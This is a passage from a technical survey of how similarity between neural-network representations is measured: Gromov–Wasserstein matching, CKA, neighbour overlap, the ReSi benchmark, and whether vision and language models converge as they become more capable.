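| OLMo-2-7B | −0.47 | −0.82 | 0.44 |

Both measures broadly show that layers become less alike the farther apart they are. In the two larger models, however, CKA tracks separation in depth much more closely than GW does. The gap could come partly from GW searches that ended in poor local minima and partly from real differences between the measures. Gahtan and colleagues kept CKA for their main analysis because they could calculate its expected value under a simple model of how layers build on one another, and they know of no such reference value for GW.

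### Vision networks and human judgements of objects

In an early use of the matching itself, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola applied GW to translation in 2018, matching word embeddings from different languages without a dictionary. Takahashi and colleagues asked a related question, whether people and vision networks arrange objects so similarly that the distances alone are enough to tell which object is which.

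The human data came from the THINGS dataset, which contains 4.7 million judgements about images of 1,854 objects. In each trial, a participant saw three objects and picked the odd one out. The researchers fitted a vector to each object so that the vectors predicted these choices, and used the similarities between the vectors as the human representation. For the networks, they computed cosine distances between the final layer's vectors for the same images. They tested 24 trained networks and three untrained architectures.

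RSA scores differed little between types of training. The correlation with the human data was around 0.4 for networks trained with class labels and for most of those trained on images alone, and around 0.5 for CLIP models, which learn from images with captions.

GW separated them much more clearly. A random one-to-one matching gets one of the 1,854 objects right on average, or about 0.05%. In the runs with the lowest GW distance, the best CLIP models matched about 20% of the objects correctly, and one reached 26.2%. Some networks trained with labels reached about 10%. No network trained on images alone did better than chance.

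The researchers repeated the analysis for coarse categories such as animals, tools and vehicles, counting a match as correct if it was in the right category. The best CLIP models reached about 50%, compared with around 15% by chance. Several networks trained with labels exceeded 40%, while those trained on images alone again stayed at chance.

The most controlled evidence for the role of labels comes from networks trained in two stages. Two SimCLR networks trained on ImageNet photographs without labels matched objects at chance level, while versions of the same architectures trained further on ImageNet labels reached about 10%. Takahashi and colleagues attribute such gains to linguistic information, but a class label is a very limited form of language, so this comparison supports the narrower claim that labels help.

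#### What a failed match means

The matching with the lowest GW distance was often poor. For most networks trained with labels or captions, the run with the lowest distance had near-chance accuracy, even though another of the 500 runs correctly matched around 10% of the objects. Differences in smoothing might explain some of these cases. In the others, the GW distance itself was lower for the worse matching, so more starting points would not have helped.

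The best matching rate among all 500 runs shows that the better matching exists, but choosing that run requires knowing the true pairs. Taking the best run also raises the chance level slightly, since the best of 500 random matchings would typically get about five objects right, or 0.3%. By this measure, the best network trained on images alone reached 1.46%, or 27 objects. This is somewhat above what random matching would produce, though Takahashi and colleagues describe it as chance level. Matching some of the categories correctly could raise the rate this far without any agreement about individual objects.

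At the category level, the best runs for most networks trained on images alone reached about 25%. The exception was a masked autoencoder, a network that learns by filling in hidden parts of images, which reached only about 15%.

A low matching rate is evidence against detailed agreement in distances, but not against shared categories. In a separate analysis, the researchers grouped each network's vectors into clusters and compared the clusters with the human categories. Except for the masked autoencoder, networks trained on images alone formed clusters that resembled the human categories about as closely as those of networks trained with labels, but GW could not reliably match these clusters to the categories.

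### Matching images to text

Matching images to text without pairs is harder because their representations mainly share coarse structure. In 2025, Schnaus and co-authors matched the two using pairwise distances. Schnaus, now writing with a different group, describes the earlier unpaired methods as limited to small datasets or to vectors averaged by class. Averaging hides differences within classes and leaves far fewer points to match.

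The 2026 method, GeoWarP, works with individual images and captions but still starts from averages:

1. Draw 10,000 images and 10,000 captions at random and divide each set into 30 clusters.
2. Match the 30 image clusters to the 30 text clusters so that CKA between the cluster centres is as high as possible.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 thirty times, and combine the results into a first estimate of how the two sets correspond.
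4. Fit a rotation that carries the image vectors as close as possible to their estimated partners.
5. Match images to captions again by distance after the rotation, refit the rotation, and repeat 100 times.

Only the cluster matching is a GW-type problem. The later steps compare images with captions directly, which is possible once there is a rotation between the two spaces. Random starting points gave little useful signal, and the quality of the cluster matching mattered more than any other choice in the method.

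Schnaus and colleagues tested GeoWarP on photographs and captions from COCO, with seven vision models and three language models. They fitted the rotation to images and captions from separate parts of the data, so the fitting data contained no matched pairs. They scored the result by the fraction of captions that lay closer to an image than its true caption did. Random matching gives 0.5 and a perfect result gives 0.

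The average score over the 21 pairs of models was 0.154, compared with 0.223 for mini-vec2vec, an earlier unpaired method. A score of 0.154 means that, for an average image, about 154 of 1,000 candidate captions would be closer to the image than the correct one. A CLIP model, trained on 400 million image–caption pairs, scored 0.0006, or fewer than one closer caption in 1,000.

This is far from recovering individual pairs, but it is enough to classify images better than chance. The researchers mapped images into the language model's space and assigned each one to the nearest class description. Accuracy averaged 47.4% on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, compared with 10% by guessing. On 100 ImageNet classes, the correct class was among the nearest five for 26.5% of images, compared with 5% by guessing. The method also found coarse matches when the photographs came from COCO and the captions from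 a different dataset, so the two sets don't have to describe the same images.

The method's success depended strongly on how similar the two representations were, as measured by CKA on known pairs. An analyst with a small paired sample could therefore use CKA to estimate whether matching without pairs is likely to succeed. A few pairs also improve the matching, and with up to 100 pairs GeoWarP did substantially better than the other methods Schnaus and colleagues tested.

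## Do the measures pass tests with known answers?

Neighbour overlap, RTD and CKA can disagree about which of two representations is closer to a third, and for ordinary trained networks nobody knows the right answer. Researchers therefore test the measures on cases where they have good reason to expect a particular answer.

### Where the answers come from

Tests on artificial points have the most certain correct answers. RTD and the symmetric RTD-lite of Wang and Hu passed the cluster test described earlier, while the original RTD-lite failed it. Even in that test, the expected order is partly a judgement about which arrangements look most alike.

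For trained networks, the evidence about the right answer is indirect:

- Two networks that make different predictions should have different representations.
- Networks trained in the same way should be more alike than networks trained in different ways.
- Within one network, neighbouring layers should be more alike than distant ones.

The history of a model can also supply an answer, as in Wang and Hu's comparison of a DeepSeek model with its Qwen relatives.

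### Sensitivity and specificity

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) borrowed two requirements from statistics in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*. A measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) and ignore changes that don't (specificity). They tested CKA, PWCCA and the orthogonal Procrustes distance. PWCCA finds directions in the two representations that correlate as strongly as possible. The orthogonal Procrustes distance rotates one representation as close as possible to the other and measures the distance that remains.

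The specificity test used BERT language models that differed only in their random starting weights. PWCCA gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two such models than between layer 7 and any other layer of the same model. CKA did much better, giving a smaller distance between the two seventh layers than between layer 7 and either layer 4 or layer 10 of a single model. Procrustes could separate layers four or five apart.

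CKA failed the sensitivity test. The researchers deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer one by one, starting with the smallest, and trained a simple classifier on the remaining components to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They counted a change as detectable once the measured change exceeded the difference between models trained from two random starts.

| Measure | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Classifier accuracy at that point (80% at the start) |
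|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

Guessing would give 50%, so CKA did not detect the loss of more than half of the classifier's advantage over chance. CKA squares the inner products, which gives the few largest components most of the weight. Neighbour overlap might do better, because the differences between very close inputs can depend on smaller components. Ding and colleagues did not test any neighbour-based or topological measure.

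They then turned the two requirements into a single score, the rank correlation between a measure's distances and the differences in accuracy. Procrustes did consistently well across benchmarks with 30,480 examples in total, although it is much older than the other measures and researchers had often overlooked it. On one set of tasks, involving accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of data, no measure did statistically better than chance.

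### The ReSi benchmark

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, extended this approach to 24 measures, including RTD and a version of neighbour overlap. They used 14 architectures and seven datasets from three domains: images, language, and graphs such as citation networks, where a model predicts the subject of each paper. The benchmark has six tests:

1. **Accuracy.** Ten networks differ only in their random seeds. Pairs with a larger difference in accuracy should be less similar.
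2. **Outputs.** For the same networks, pairs whose predictions differ more on individual inputs should be less similar.
3. **Random labels.** Groups of five networks learn from data in which different shares of the labels are random.
4. **Shortcuts.** The training data contain an extra feature that reveals the label, such as a coloured dot in each image. The groups differ in how reliable this feature is.
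5. **Augmentation.** The groups differ in how heavily the researchers altered the training data, for example by adding noise to images or replacing words.
6. **Layer order.** Similarity should fall as the distance between two layers of a network grows.

Tests 1, 2 and 6 use rank correlations, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. In tests 3 to 5, networks from the same group should be more similar than networks from different groups. To compute the score, all pairs of networks are ranked from most to least similar. For each same-group pair, the share of same-group pairs is calculated among all pairs up to and including it, and the score is the average of these shares. The score is 1 if all the same-group pairs come first. With three groups of five networks, 30 of the 105 pairs are same-group pairs, so a random order scores about 0.3. With two groups, it scores about 0.45.

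The benchmark measures neighbour overlap as Jaccard overlap with k = 10 and cosine distance. It searches for neighbours in the whole test set, which has up to 10,000 inputs, but computes RTD on the default subsets of 500 inputs. For language models, it uses the vector of the token from which the model makes its prediction. The table below averages the published results over the architectures and datasets in each domain.

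| Domain | Test | Jaccard | RTD | CKA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs | Outputs | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| | Random labels | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| | Shortcuts | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| | Augmentation | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| | Layer order | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Language | Outputs | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| | Random labels | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
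| | Shortcuts | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| | Augmentation | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| | Layer order | 0.96 | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Images | Outputs | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| | Random labels (CIFAR-100 only) | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| | Shortcuts | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| | Augmentation | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| | Layer order | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

No measure ranked first in every domain. When Klabunde and colleagues ranked 24 measures across the tests, CKA came first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard ranked first for images, and neighbour-based measures also did well on graphs. Procrustes ranked in the upper half in all three domains. The topological measures generally did worse than the neighbour-based ones, but RTD has clear strengths, particularly in detecting random labels in image networks.

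Jaccard may lead on the output test for images because it compares each image's neighbours. If one network misclassifies a dog as a cat, the image probably lies among cats in that network's representation, so most of its neighbours change. In a table of all pairwise distances, the same error changes only one row and one column.

However, the correlations with outputs are low for every measure. Their statistical significance is also doubtful, because the 45 pairs come from only ten networks. Each network appears in nine pairs, so the pairs are not independent.

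The accuracy test was even less informative. On ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the average correlations for Jaccard, RTD and CKA were all within 0.03 of zero. One reason may be that two networks can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes. Ding and colleagues had reduced this problem by comparing every representation with the most accurate one, whereas the ReSi test compares all pairs.

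RTD's worst result, on the layers of language models, depends on how the researchers prepared the vectors. Its correlation with layer distance was 0.37 with a single token's vector and 0.92 with the average of all token vectors (excluding SmolLM2, for which the benchmark has no averaged vectors). RTD was also slow, averaging 287 seconds per comparison for BERT, compared with under two seconds for Jaccard and about a tenth of a second for CKA. These times are only a rough guide because the machines varied.

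These results support neighbour overlap as a general-purpose measure for image and graph networks. They provide less evidence about its best-known use, comparing vision models with language models, because every ReSi test stays within one domain. The benchmark also did not vary k.

GW is not among the 24 measures. Takahashi and colleagues tested its matchings against known pairs, but a good score on that test would not show that a smaller GW distance means more similar models.

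### Passing for the wrong reason

A measure can pass some of these tests without comparing how the inputs are arranged. One of the 24 measures computes only the difference in length between the average vectors of the two representations. It scored a perfect 1.00 on the random-label test for ResNet-18, an image network, on CIFAR-100, while Jaccard scored 0.42 and CKA 0.45. Networks trained on random labels apparently differ from the others in the overall size of their activations, which a single number can capture.

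For BERT on film reviews, Procrustes scored 0.49 on this test, while a version that does not scale the representations to the same size scored 0.86. Scaling removes information that helps here, and neighbour overlap never uses that information.

A measure can also fail a test when its result is correct. In the graph version of the random-label test, each network in a group received its own random labels. Networks that memorise different labels need not place the same inputs close together, so a low neighbour overlap between them may be correct. The test still counts it against the measure because the networks belong to the same group. The shortcut test is better designed in this respect, because all the networks in a group learn to use the same feature to a similar degree. However, it is too easy for image networks, where all four measures in the table average at least 0.96.

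### Is behaviour the right standard?

Tests 1 and 2 evaluate a measure of internal structure using the network's outputs. One objection is that two networks can produce the same outputs while differing internally, so a measure that correctly detects the difference scores worse. The groups in tests 3 to 5 do not fully avoid this problem, because the researchers used accuracy to check that the groups differed and dropped some that did not.

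In their survey, Klabunde and colleagues accept much of the objection. They conclude that one cannot generally expect representational and behavioural measures to correlate. But they argue that if two networks behave very differently, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification step explains the whole difference. Outputs have a clear meaning, so researchers can use them to identify a measure that misses important differences.

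*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) reports the same asymmetry in experiments. It defines similarity in three ways, using rotations, rotations with scaling, or more general affine maps. As representational similarity approached 1, so did the probability that the two representations' accuracies were within 5% of each other. But the accuracies were often just as close when similarity was low.

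A perfect neighbour overlap doesn't guarantee that a simple classifier will work equally well on both representations. Suppose that in the first representation the inputs form four tight clusters at the corners of a square, with one class in the top two clusters and another in the bottom two. A straight line separates the classes perfectly. In the second representation, the top-right and bottom-right clusters have swapped places, so each class occupies two opposite corners and no straight line can classify more than three of the four clusters correctly. Yet as long as each cluster has more than k inputs, every input keeps its k nearest neighbours, and neighbour overlap is 1.

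Outputs can also change when a measure correctly shows no difference. If the final classifier has no constant terms, doubling every vector in the last layer leaves all predicted classes the same but raises the probability of the predicted class, for example from 73% to 88% when there are two classes. Neighbour overlap, CKA and RSA stay the same. The ReSi output test counts the doubling as a difference only if it compares probabilities rather than predicted classes.

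Another test uses how the models were made as the known answer. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) judges a measure by whether it separates models with different architectures or training methods and groups those made in the same way. For brain recordings, the measure should separate different regions of the cortex and match the same region across people.

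This standard doesn't depend on outputs, but it assumes that models made differently have different representations. That assumption is reasonable when choosing a measure to tell models apart, but it is a problem when studying whether capable models converge on similar representations despite different architectures and training. If they do converge, a measure that correctly detects the similarity will score poorly on this test.

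## Do more capable models agree more on neighbours?

Neighbour overlap is best known for its use as evidence that models become more alike as they improve. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proposes that networks with different training data, objectives and modalities are converging on one representation, a statistical model of the world that produced their data. Other researchers have since repeated its main experiment with different measures, layers and models, and found that these choices affect whether the trend appears.

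### Reasons to expect convergence

The paper gives three reasons. Every task a network must solve rules out some representations, so few remain for a network that solves many tasks. Larger networks can compute more functions, so they are more likely to reach the best representation, if there is one. Deep networks also tend towards simple solutions, which should keep large networks from learning needlessly different ones.

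The researchers also work through an idealised case. Suppose that the world is a series of separate events, and that a network learns to tell whether two observations, a and b, occurred close together in time or come from unrelated moments. Under mild conditions, the ideal network f gives them the inner product

$$\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + c ,$$

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together and c is a constant. If each event has exactly one image and one description, these probabilities are the same for images and text. An image network and a text network would then arrive at the same inner products, up to the constant.

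Real captions leave out much of what an image contains, so the argument is exact only in the idealised world. It also implies far more than shared neighbours, because it covers the inner product of every pair of inputs.

### The original experiments

One experiment compared 78 vision models with one another. The researchers counted how many of 19 classification tasks each model solved, where solving a task meant reaching at least 80% of the best model's performance. They grouped the models by this count and computed the neighbour overlap within each group, using 1,000 photographs of places and k = 10. Groups whose models solved more tasks had higher overlap.

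Capability is hard to separate from training data in this experiment. Sixty of the models are trained ResNets, a standard type of convolutional network, and almost every one learned from a different collection of images, many of them synthetic. A network trained only on synthetic images may do badly on real photographs and arrange them unusually, so the low overlap among weak models could come from their varied training data.

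The better-known experiment compared vision models with language models on 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia, again with k = 10. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The vision models were transformers of several sizes, trained in five ways, including DINOv2, which uses images alone, and CLIP, which uses images with captions. The score for each pair of models was the highest overlap among all pairs of layers.

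The researchers measured language performance on OpenWebText in bits per byte, the average number of bits a model would need to encode each byte of text. Lower values mean better prediction. Overlap rose roughly linearly as prediction improved, and better vision models also overlapped more with language models. CLIP models had the highest overlap, but it fell after further training on ImageNet classification, so improving a model at one task can make it less similar to language models.

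The highest score was only about 0.16, which means that an image and its caption shared an average of about 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours, compared with 0.1 by chance. The researchers leave open whether the gap between this score and the maximum of 1 is noise or a sign of major differences.

Some of the gap probably comes from the captions. In a further test, the researchers used a language model to shorten detailed captions to various lengths, and overlap was higher with longer captions. Short captions therefore limit the score, however good the two models are. Nobody knows how high that limit is for the Wikipedia captions, so 0.16 can't be read as the share of structure the models have in common.

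### A trend that depended on the measure from the start

The researchers first tried CKA and found only a "very weak trend", even among models of the same modality. They then switched to neighbour overlap, arguing that CKA is too strict because it also compares how far apart models place unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates.

That is a reasonable argument, but they chose the measure after seeing that another one gave a weaker result. To examine the difference, they used CKNNA, which combines CKA with neighbour overlap, and varied k. The rise in similarity with capability was clearest at small k and became less conclusive as k approached 1,024, where CKNNA becomes equal to CKA.

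Gröger and colleagues later found a correlation of 0.86 between uncorrected CKA and language-model capability. The two findings may still be compatible, because a correlation measures how consistently a score rises, not how much. If CKA rose from 0.50 to 0.52 in even steps across a series of models, the correlation would be 1.

### Trends after calibration

Larger models usually have wider layers and more of them, and both raise the highest CKA that a search finds by chance. Either effect could therefore make CKA rise with capability.

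To test this, Gröger and colleagues repeated the experiment with 12 language models and 17 vision models, which makes 204 pairs. They calibrated the highest score over all layers by shuffling the pairing of images and captions. For each measure, they then correlated the scores with the capability ranking of the language models:

| Measure | Correlation with capability, uncorrected | After calibration |
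|---|---|---|
| CKA (linear) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA (debiased) | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (DINOv2 models only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CKNNA, k = 10 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Cycle-kNN, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The global measures lost most of their trend, while the neighbour-based ones kept theirs. This difference held with stricter and looser thresholds, and with bits per byte instead of the ranking.

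Calibration was very unlikely to remove the trend in neighbour overlap. The chance level is the same for every pair of models, so calibration shifts and rescales all the scores almost equally, which leaves a correlation nearly unchanged. The result rules out inflated chance scores as an explanation for the original trend, but not other differences between strong and weak language models, such as their training data.

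The remaining CKA correlation of 0.45 is also weak evidence that there is no trend. The 204 pairs involve only 12 language models from three families. As a rough guide, a correlation of 0.45 among 12 independent models has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.8, which is consistent with either no trend or a strong one.

After calibration, the correlation for debiased CKA fell from 0.65 to about zero. Calibration should have had little effect, because debiased CKA should have a chance level of zero for any pair of layers, and with 1,024 inputs its chance scores have a standard deviation of only about 0.0014. When Shi and colleagues calibrated debiased CKA within families of language models, its trends changed by 0.06 or less. The two teams may have computed debiased CKA differently.

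From these results, Gröger and colleagues propose a narrower claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It states that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhoods, meaning they increasingly agree on which inputs are close together. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, because models that agreed on the whole arrangement would also agree on neighbours.

Koepke and colleagues object to the word "local" because ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs are about 1% of the set, which in their view captures only coarse categories. The "local" agreement that survived calibration and the "global" agreement that disappeared could then both reflect the same coarse structure, which would make the contrast less meaningful. However, the difference in chance levels, rather than this objection, explains why calibration removed one trend and left the other.

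### Video and audio

Gröger and colleagues also compared the language models with VideoMAE, a family of video models, on 1,024 captioned videos. Calibrated CKA again showed no trend with capability. Neighbour overlap rose with language-model capability for the two larger video models but not for the two smaller ones. They suggest that a weak video model limits agreement, however capable the language model is.

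Koepke and colleagues found a weaker pattern with about 1,000 inputs. Neighbour overlap rose only slightly with language performance for a newer video model, VideoMAE-v2, and stayed flat for an audio model, Dasheng. The audio captions were very short, which may have kept the scores low for every language model. Both teams used neighbour overlap, so the difference between their video results must come from the models, the videos or other parts of the procedure.

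### Can calibration remove a real trend?

Shi and colleagues argue that the loss of the CKA trend could come from calibrating a maximum over layers. Their argument starts from the exact chance level of CKA for a single pair of layers. If K and L are the tables of centred inner products, the average CKA over all random pairings is

$$\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}(K)\,\mathrm{PR}(L)}}{n-1}, \qquad \mathrm{PR}(K)=\frac{\left(\sum_i K_{ii}\right)^2}{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2} .$$

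The participation ratio (PR) measures a layer's effective dimension. If the vectors vary equally in r directions and not at all in others, PR is r. With 1,024 inputs and an effective dimension of 100 in both layers, the chance level is about 0.10. Raising one layer's effective dimension to 400 doubles the chance level to about 0.20.

The effective dimension differs between layers, so the chance level does too. When the analyst shuffles the inputs and takes the maximum again, it usually comes from the layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the layers that score highest under the true pairing.

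Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small language model has a best CKA of 0.60 with some vision model, and that the highest chance level among its layers is 0.20. Its calibrated maximum is about (0.60 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20) = 0.50. A larger model has a best CKA of 0.70, but the highest chance level among its layers is 0.60, so its calibrated maximum is (0.70 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60) = 0.25. If the layers that produced the 0.70 have a chance level of 0.30, calibrating them alone would give (0.70 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30) = 0.57. The calibrated maximum has fallen by half even though the agreement between the best layers has risen.

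The calibrated maximum is still valid for testing whether a search over unrelated layers could have produced the observed score. It is less suitable for judging which of two models agrees more with a third, because the score and the threshold can come from different layers.

To see whether this happens in real models, the team compared four families of language models with the same 17 vision models. For each vision model, they computed the rank correlation between the maximum CKA and language-model size, and then averaged these correlations:

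| Language models | Parameters | Trend in CKA, uncorrected | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In the first three families, the highest chance level grew at least as fast as the uncorrected CKA, and calibration removed or reversed the trend. In Pythia, CKA rose by 0.024 with each doubling of parameters, while the threshold rose by only 0.0063, so the trend remained after calibration. Calibration hardly changed the trend in neighbour overlap in any family.

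The explanation also led to successful predictions. For the last three families, the researchers forecast the thresholds from each model's vectors separately, before computing any scores that involved the new models. They then combined these forecasts with the uncorrected scores to predict which of two Pythia models would score higher after calibration. This method gave a prediction in 352 of 357 comparisons, and all 352 were correct. The researchers had also predicted that calibration would weaken the overall Pythia trend, but it did not.

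#### What happens at fixed layers

Choosing the layers in advance is the most direct way to avoid the problem. When Shi and colleagues kept the original preprocessing but used only the middle layer or only the last layer, calibration did not change the sign of the CKA trend in any of the four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

However, a mismatch between the layers that set the score and those that set the threshold can't fully explain the reversal. On LLaMA-1, the researchers also calibrated each pair of layers separately and then took the maximum. The trend still reversed, to −0.88, although they had expected it to keep its sign because each score now had its own threshold. The LLaMA-1 trend kept its sign only when the layers were fixed in advance.

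The LLaMA-1 reversal also rests on very few models. The team tested three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA. Three models can be ranked in only six orders, so even a perfect trend would occur by chance one time in six. Comparing them with 17 vision models doesn't help, because the same three language models appear in every comparison. Larger models are also deeper and wider, so the data cannot separate the effects of size, depth and width.

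### Preprocessing can reverse the trend in neighbour overlap

Calibration hardly affects the trend in neighbour overlap, but preparing the vectors differently can reverse it. The original protocol clamps unusually large activations before scaling each vector to unit length. With this preprocessing, Shi and colleagues found that the trend with model size in the middle layers of BLOOMZ was 0.84 for neighbour overlap and 0.70 for CKA. When they scaled the vectors without clamping, the trends became −0.92 and −1.00. All four figures are corrected for the average chance score.

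The models and inputs were the same in both cases, so the clamping must have caused the change. One possible reason is that the largest activations become more extreme as BLOOMZ models grow. Without clamping, a few coordinates would then increasingly determine which captions are neighbours, and these coordinates may be only weakly related to what the captions describe.

These figures cover one model family at one depth, so they don't overturn the trend across all the language models. But they do limit the claim that larger models agree more on neighbours, because for BLOOMZ it holds only if the vectors are clamped, and there is no independent reason to regard the clamped vectors as the true representation.

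### The trend disappears for finer neighbourhoods

The result also depends on the size of the neighbourhood. Koepke and colleagues found no rise in agreement as capability increased when k was 10 among a million candidates, but they did find one when k was 1% of the candidates, the same proportion as in the original experiment.

Both results use neighbour overlap, so a change of measure can't explain the difference. But at k = 10 all the scores are close to zero, so a trend would be hard to see.

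### Do recent language models continue the trend?

If overlap rises with capability, a line fitted to the models available in 2024 should predict the scores of newer ones. Koepke and colleagues tested this with 55 language models, from BLOOMZ to recent releases. They kept the original study's 1,024 images and captions, k = 10 and search over layers, and compared each language model with DINOv2. They counted a model as new if it beat Llama-3-70B, the strongest model in the original study, on at least one benchmark.

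To judge the predictions, they used

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2} ,$$

where y<sub>i</sub> is the overlap of a new model with DINOv2, ŷ<sub>i</sub> is the value that the old line predicts, and ȳ is the average overlap of the new models. Perfect predictions give 1. Predicting the average for every model gives 0, and anything worse gives a negative value.

The result depended on how they measured capability:

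- On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations for a text, R² was 0.30. On Wikitext, which tests text prediction, it was 0.49. The old trend therefore partly continued.
- On four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, R² was between −1.75 and −0.58. These were ARC Challenge (science questions), GSM8K (arithmetic word problems), MMLU (general knowledge) and LogiQA2 (logic).

An R² of −1.75 means the squared errors were 2.75 times as large as they would have been if the average had been used as the prediction. The new models' overlap with DINOv2 appeared to level off while their benchmark scores kept rising.

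Restricting the analysis to base models, which have not been trained further on instructions and reasoning, made R² even lower, between −5.11 and −1.34. This suggests that the poor fit isn't explained by developers now adding such training, which could raise benchmark scores without bringing the representations closer to those of vision models.

R² can be very negative even when the errors are small. Suppose that three new models have overlaps of 0.15, 0.16 and 0.17, and the old line predicts 0.18 for each. The average error is only 0.02, but R² is −6 because the three scores are so close together. The negative values mean only that the old line predicts the new scores worse than their own average would. They don't show whether the line still ranks the new models correctly, or whether new models agree less with DINOv2 than old ones did.

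A straight line was also a doubtful choice for GSM8K. In the original study, HellaSwag scores rose roughly linearly with overlap, but GSM8K scores stayed low and then rose steeply among the models with the highest overlap. Extrapolating from a line fitted to such a curve would probably fail even if the underlying relationship continued. But this objection applies only to GSM8K, and the predictions also failed on the other three reasoning benchmarks.

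With calibrated CKA and RSA, the old trends did not predict the new models even on HellaSwag and Wikitext. The trends therefore partly continued only for neighbour overlap, and only on benchmarks close to what language models learn in pretraining. Koepke and colleagues give these benchmarks less weight because many recent models already score near the maximum on them.

#### The limit may come from the vision model

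In this test only the language models improved. If DINOv2 lacks a distinction that newer language models make, improving those models further can't raise their agreement with it. Koepke and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but they found the same levelling off with all four sizes of DINOv2, which makes it less likely that a small vision model was the cause. However, all four sizes were trained with the same method, so they may have the same limits.

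The captions could impose a similar limit, because every language model read the same short Wikipedia texts. In a separate experiment on ImageNet, longer captions raised the agreement between vision and language models, as measured by CKA and RSA, but the gain stopped at around 100 to 250 words. Agreement was still well below that between two vision models or two language models. More detailed captions might therefore raise the level at which agreement plateaus for recent models, but would probably not remove the plateau. A fuller test of the hypothesis would use newer vision models as well as newer language models, which the team leaves to future work.

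## Do models share distances, or only who is near whom?

Two models that agree on every distance between inputs must also agree on every neighbour. The reverse is false, because an order-preserving change of distances leaves every neighbour set as it was. In table X of the four-point example, squaring turns the distances 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7 into 1, 4, 9, 16, 36 and 49, and neighbour overlap is still 1 at every k. But D, which was 7 times as far from A as B was, is now 49 times as far. (No actual points have these squared distances, because 9 for A–C is more than 1 + 4 for A–B and B–C, but a neighbour search uses only the order.)

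Image and language models might therefore share many neighbours but still differ in the distances between items. Several teams have tried to test this directly, and they disagree about what their results mean.

### Ordering the criteria by strength

Shi and colleagues rank the ways two representations can agree, from strongest to weakest. If two representations agree exactly on one row of the table below, they also agree on every row beneath it, but not necessarily on the rows above.

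| What has to match | Measure that is exactly 1 in this case |
|---|---|
| All distances, up to a common factor | CKA (linear) |
| All distances, up to a common factor and an added constant | RSA with Pearson correlation |
| The order of all distances | RSA with Spearman correlation |
| Each input's ranking of the others | TSI |
| Each input's k nearest neighbours | Neighbour overlap |

The only result stronger than the first row is a match of the raw distances, with no rescaling. The idealised argument in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* implies agreement at that level, but the paper's main evidence is neighbour overlap, which belongs in the bottom row.

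Minimum spanning trees (the shortest sets of links that connect all inputs) don't fit into this sequence. The order of all distances determines the tree, but trees and neighbour sets don't determine each other. For example, X and Y have the same tree, A–B, B–C and C–D, but B's nearest neighbour is A in X and C in Y.

Four points are also enough to show the opposite case, where the tree changes but the neighbour sets do not. Let P be (0, 0), Q be (0, 1), R be (3, 0) and S be (3.1, 1). The tree links P to Q, R to S, and P to R, because P–R (3) is slightly shorter than Q–S (3.1). If S moves to (2.9, 1), Q–S becomes shorter than P–R and replaces it in the tree. Every point still ranks the other three in the same order, so no neighbour set changes for any k.

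The table covers only exact agreement. Below that, a measure near the top can score high while one near the bottom scores low. Suppose that the squared distances in Y are an increasing function of those in X plus independent random errors. When both effects are small and n is large, Shi and colleagues show that

$$1-\mathrm{CKA}\approx b+\frac{\sigma^2}{2\varsigma^2},$$

where b is the loss from the increasing function alone, σ is the size of the errors and ς is the overall spread of the squared distances. Errors a tenth as large as the spread lower CKA by only 0.005. They can still replace many neighbours, because the gaps between an input's closest candidates are often much smaller than the overall spread.

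### A test of local distances

Gröger and colleagues tested whether models agree on how far away their neighbours are. They used a version of CKA that replaces the inner product of two vectors with

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The analyst chooses the bandwidth σ. With a small σ, only very close inputs get values noticeably above zero, so the score should depend on local distances.

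At σ = 0.1, vision and language models had raw scores near 1, but the calibrated scores were about zero, and the agreement was not significant for most pairs. Agreement appeared at σ = 0.5 and persisted at 2 and 5. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the models agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how close those neighbours are.

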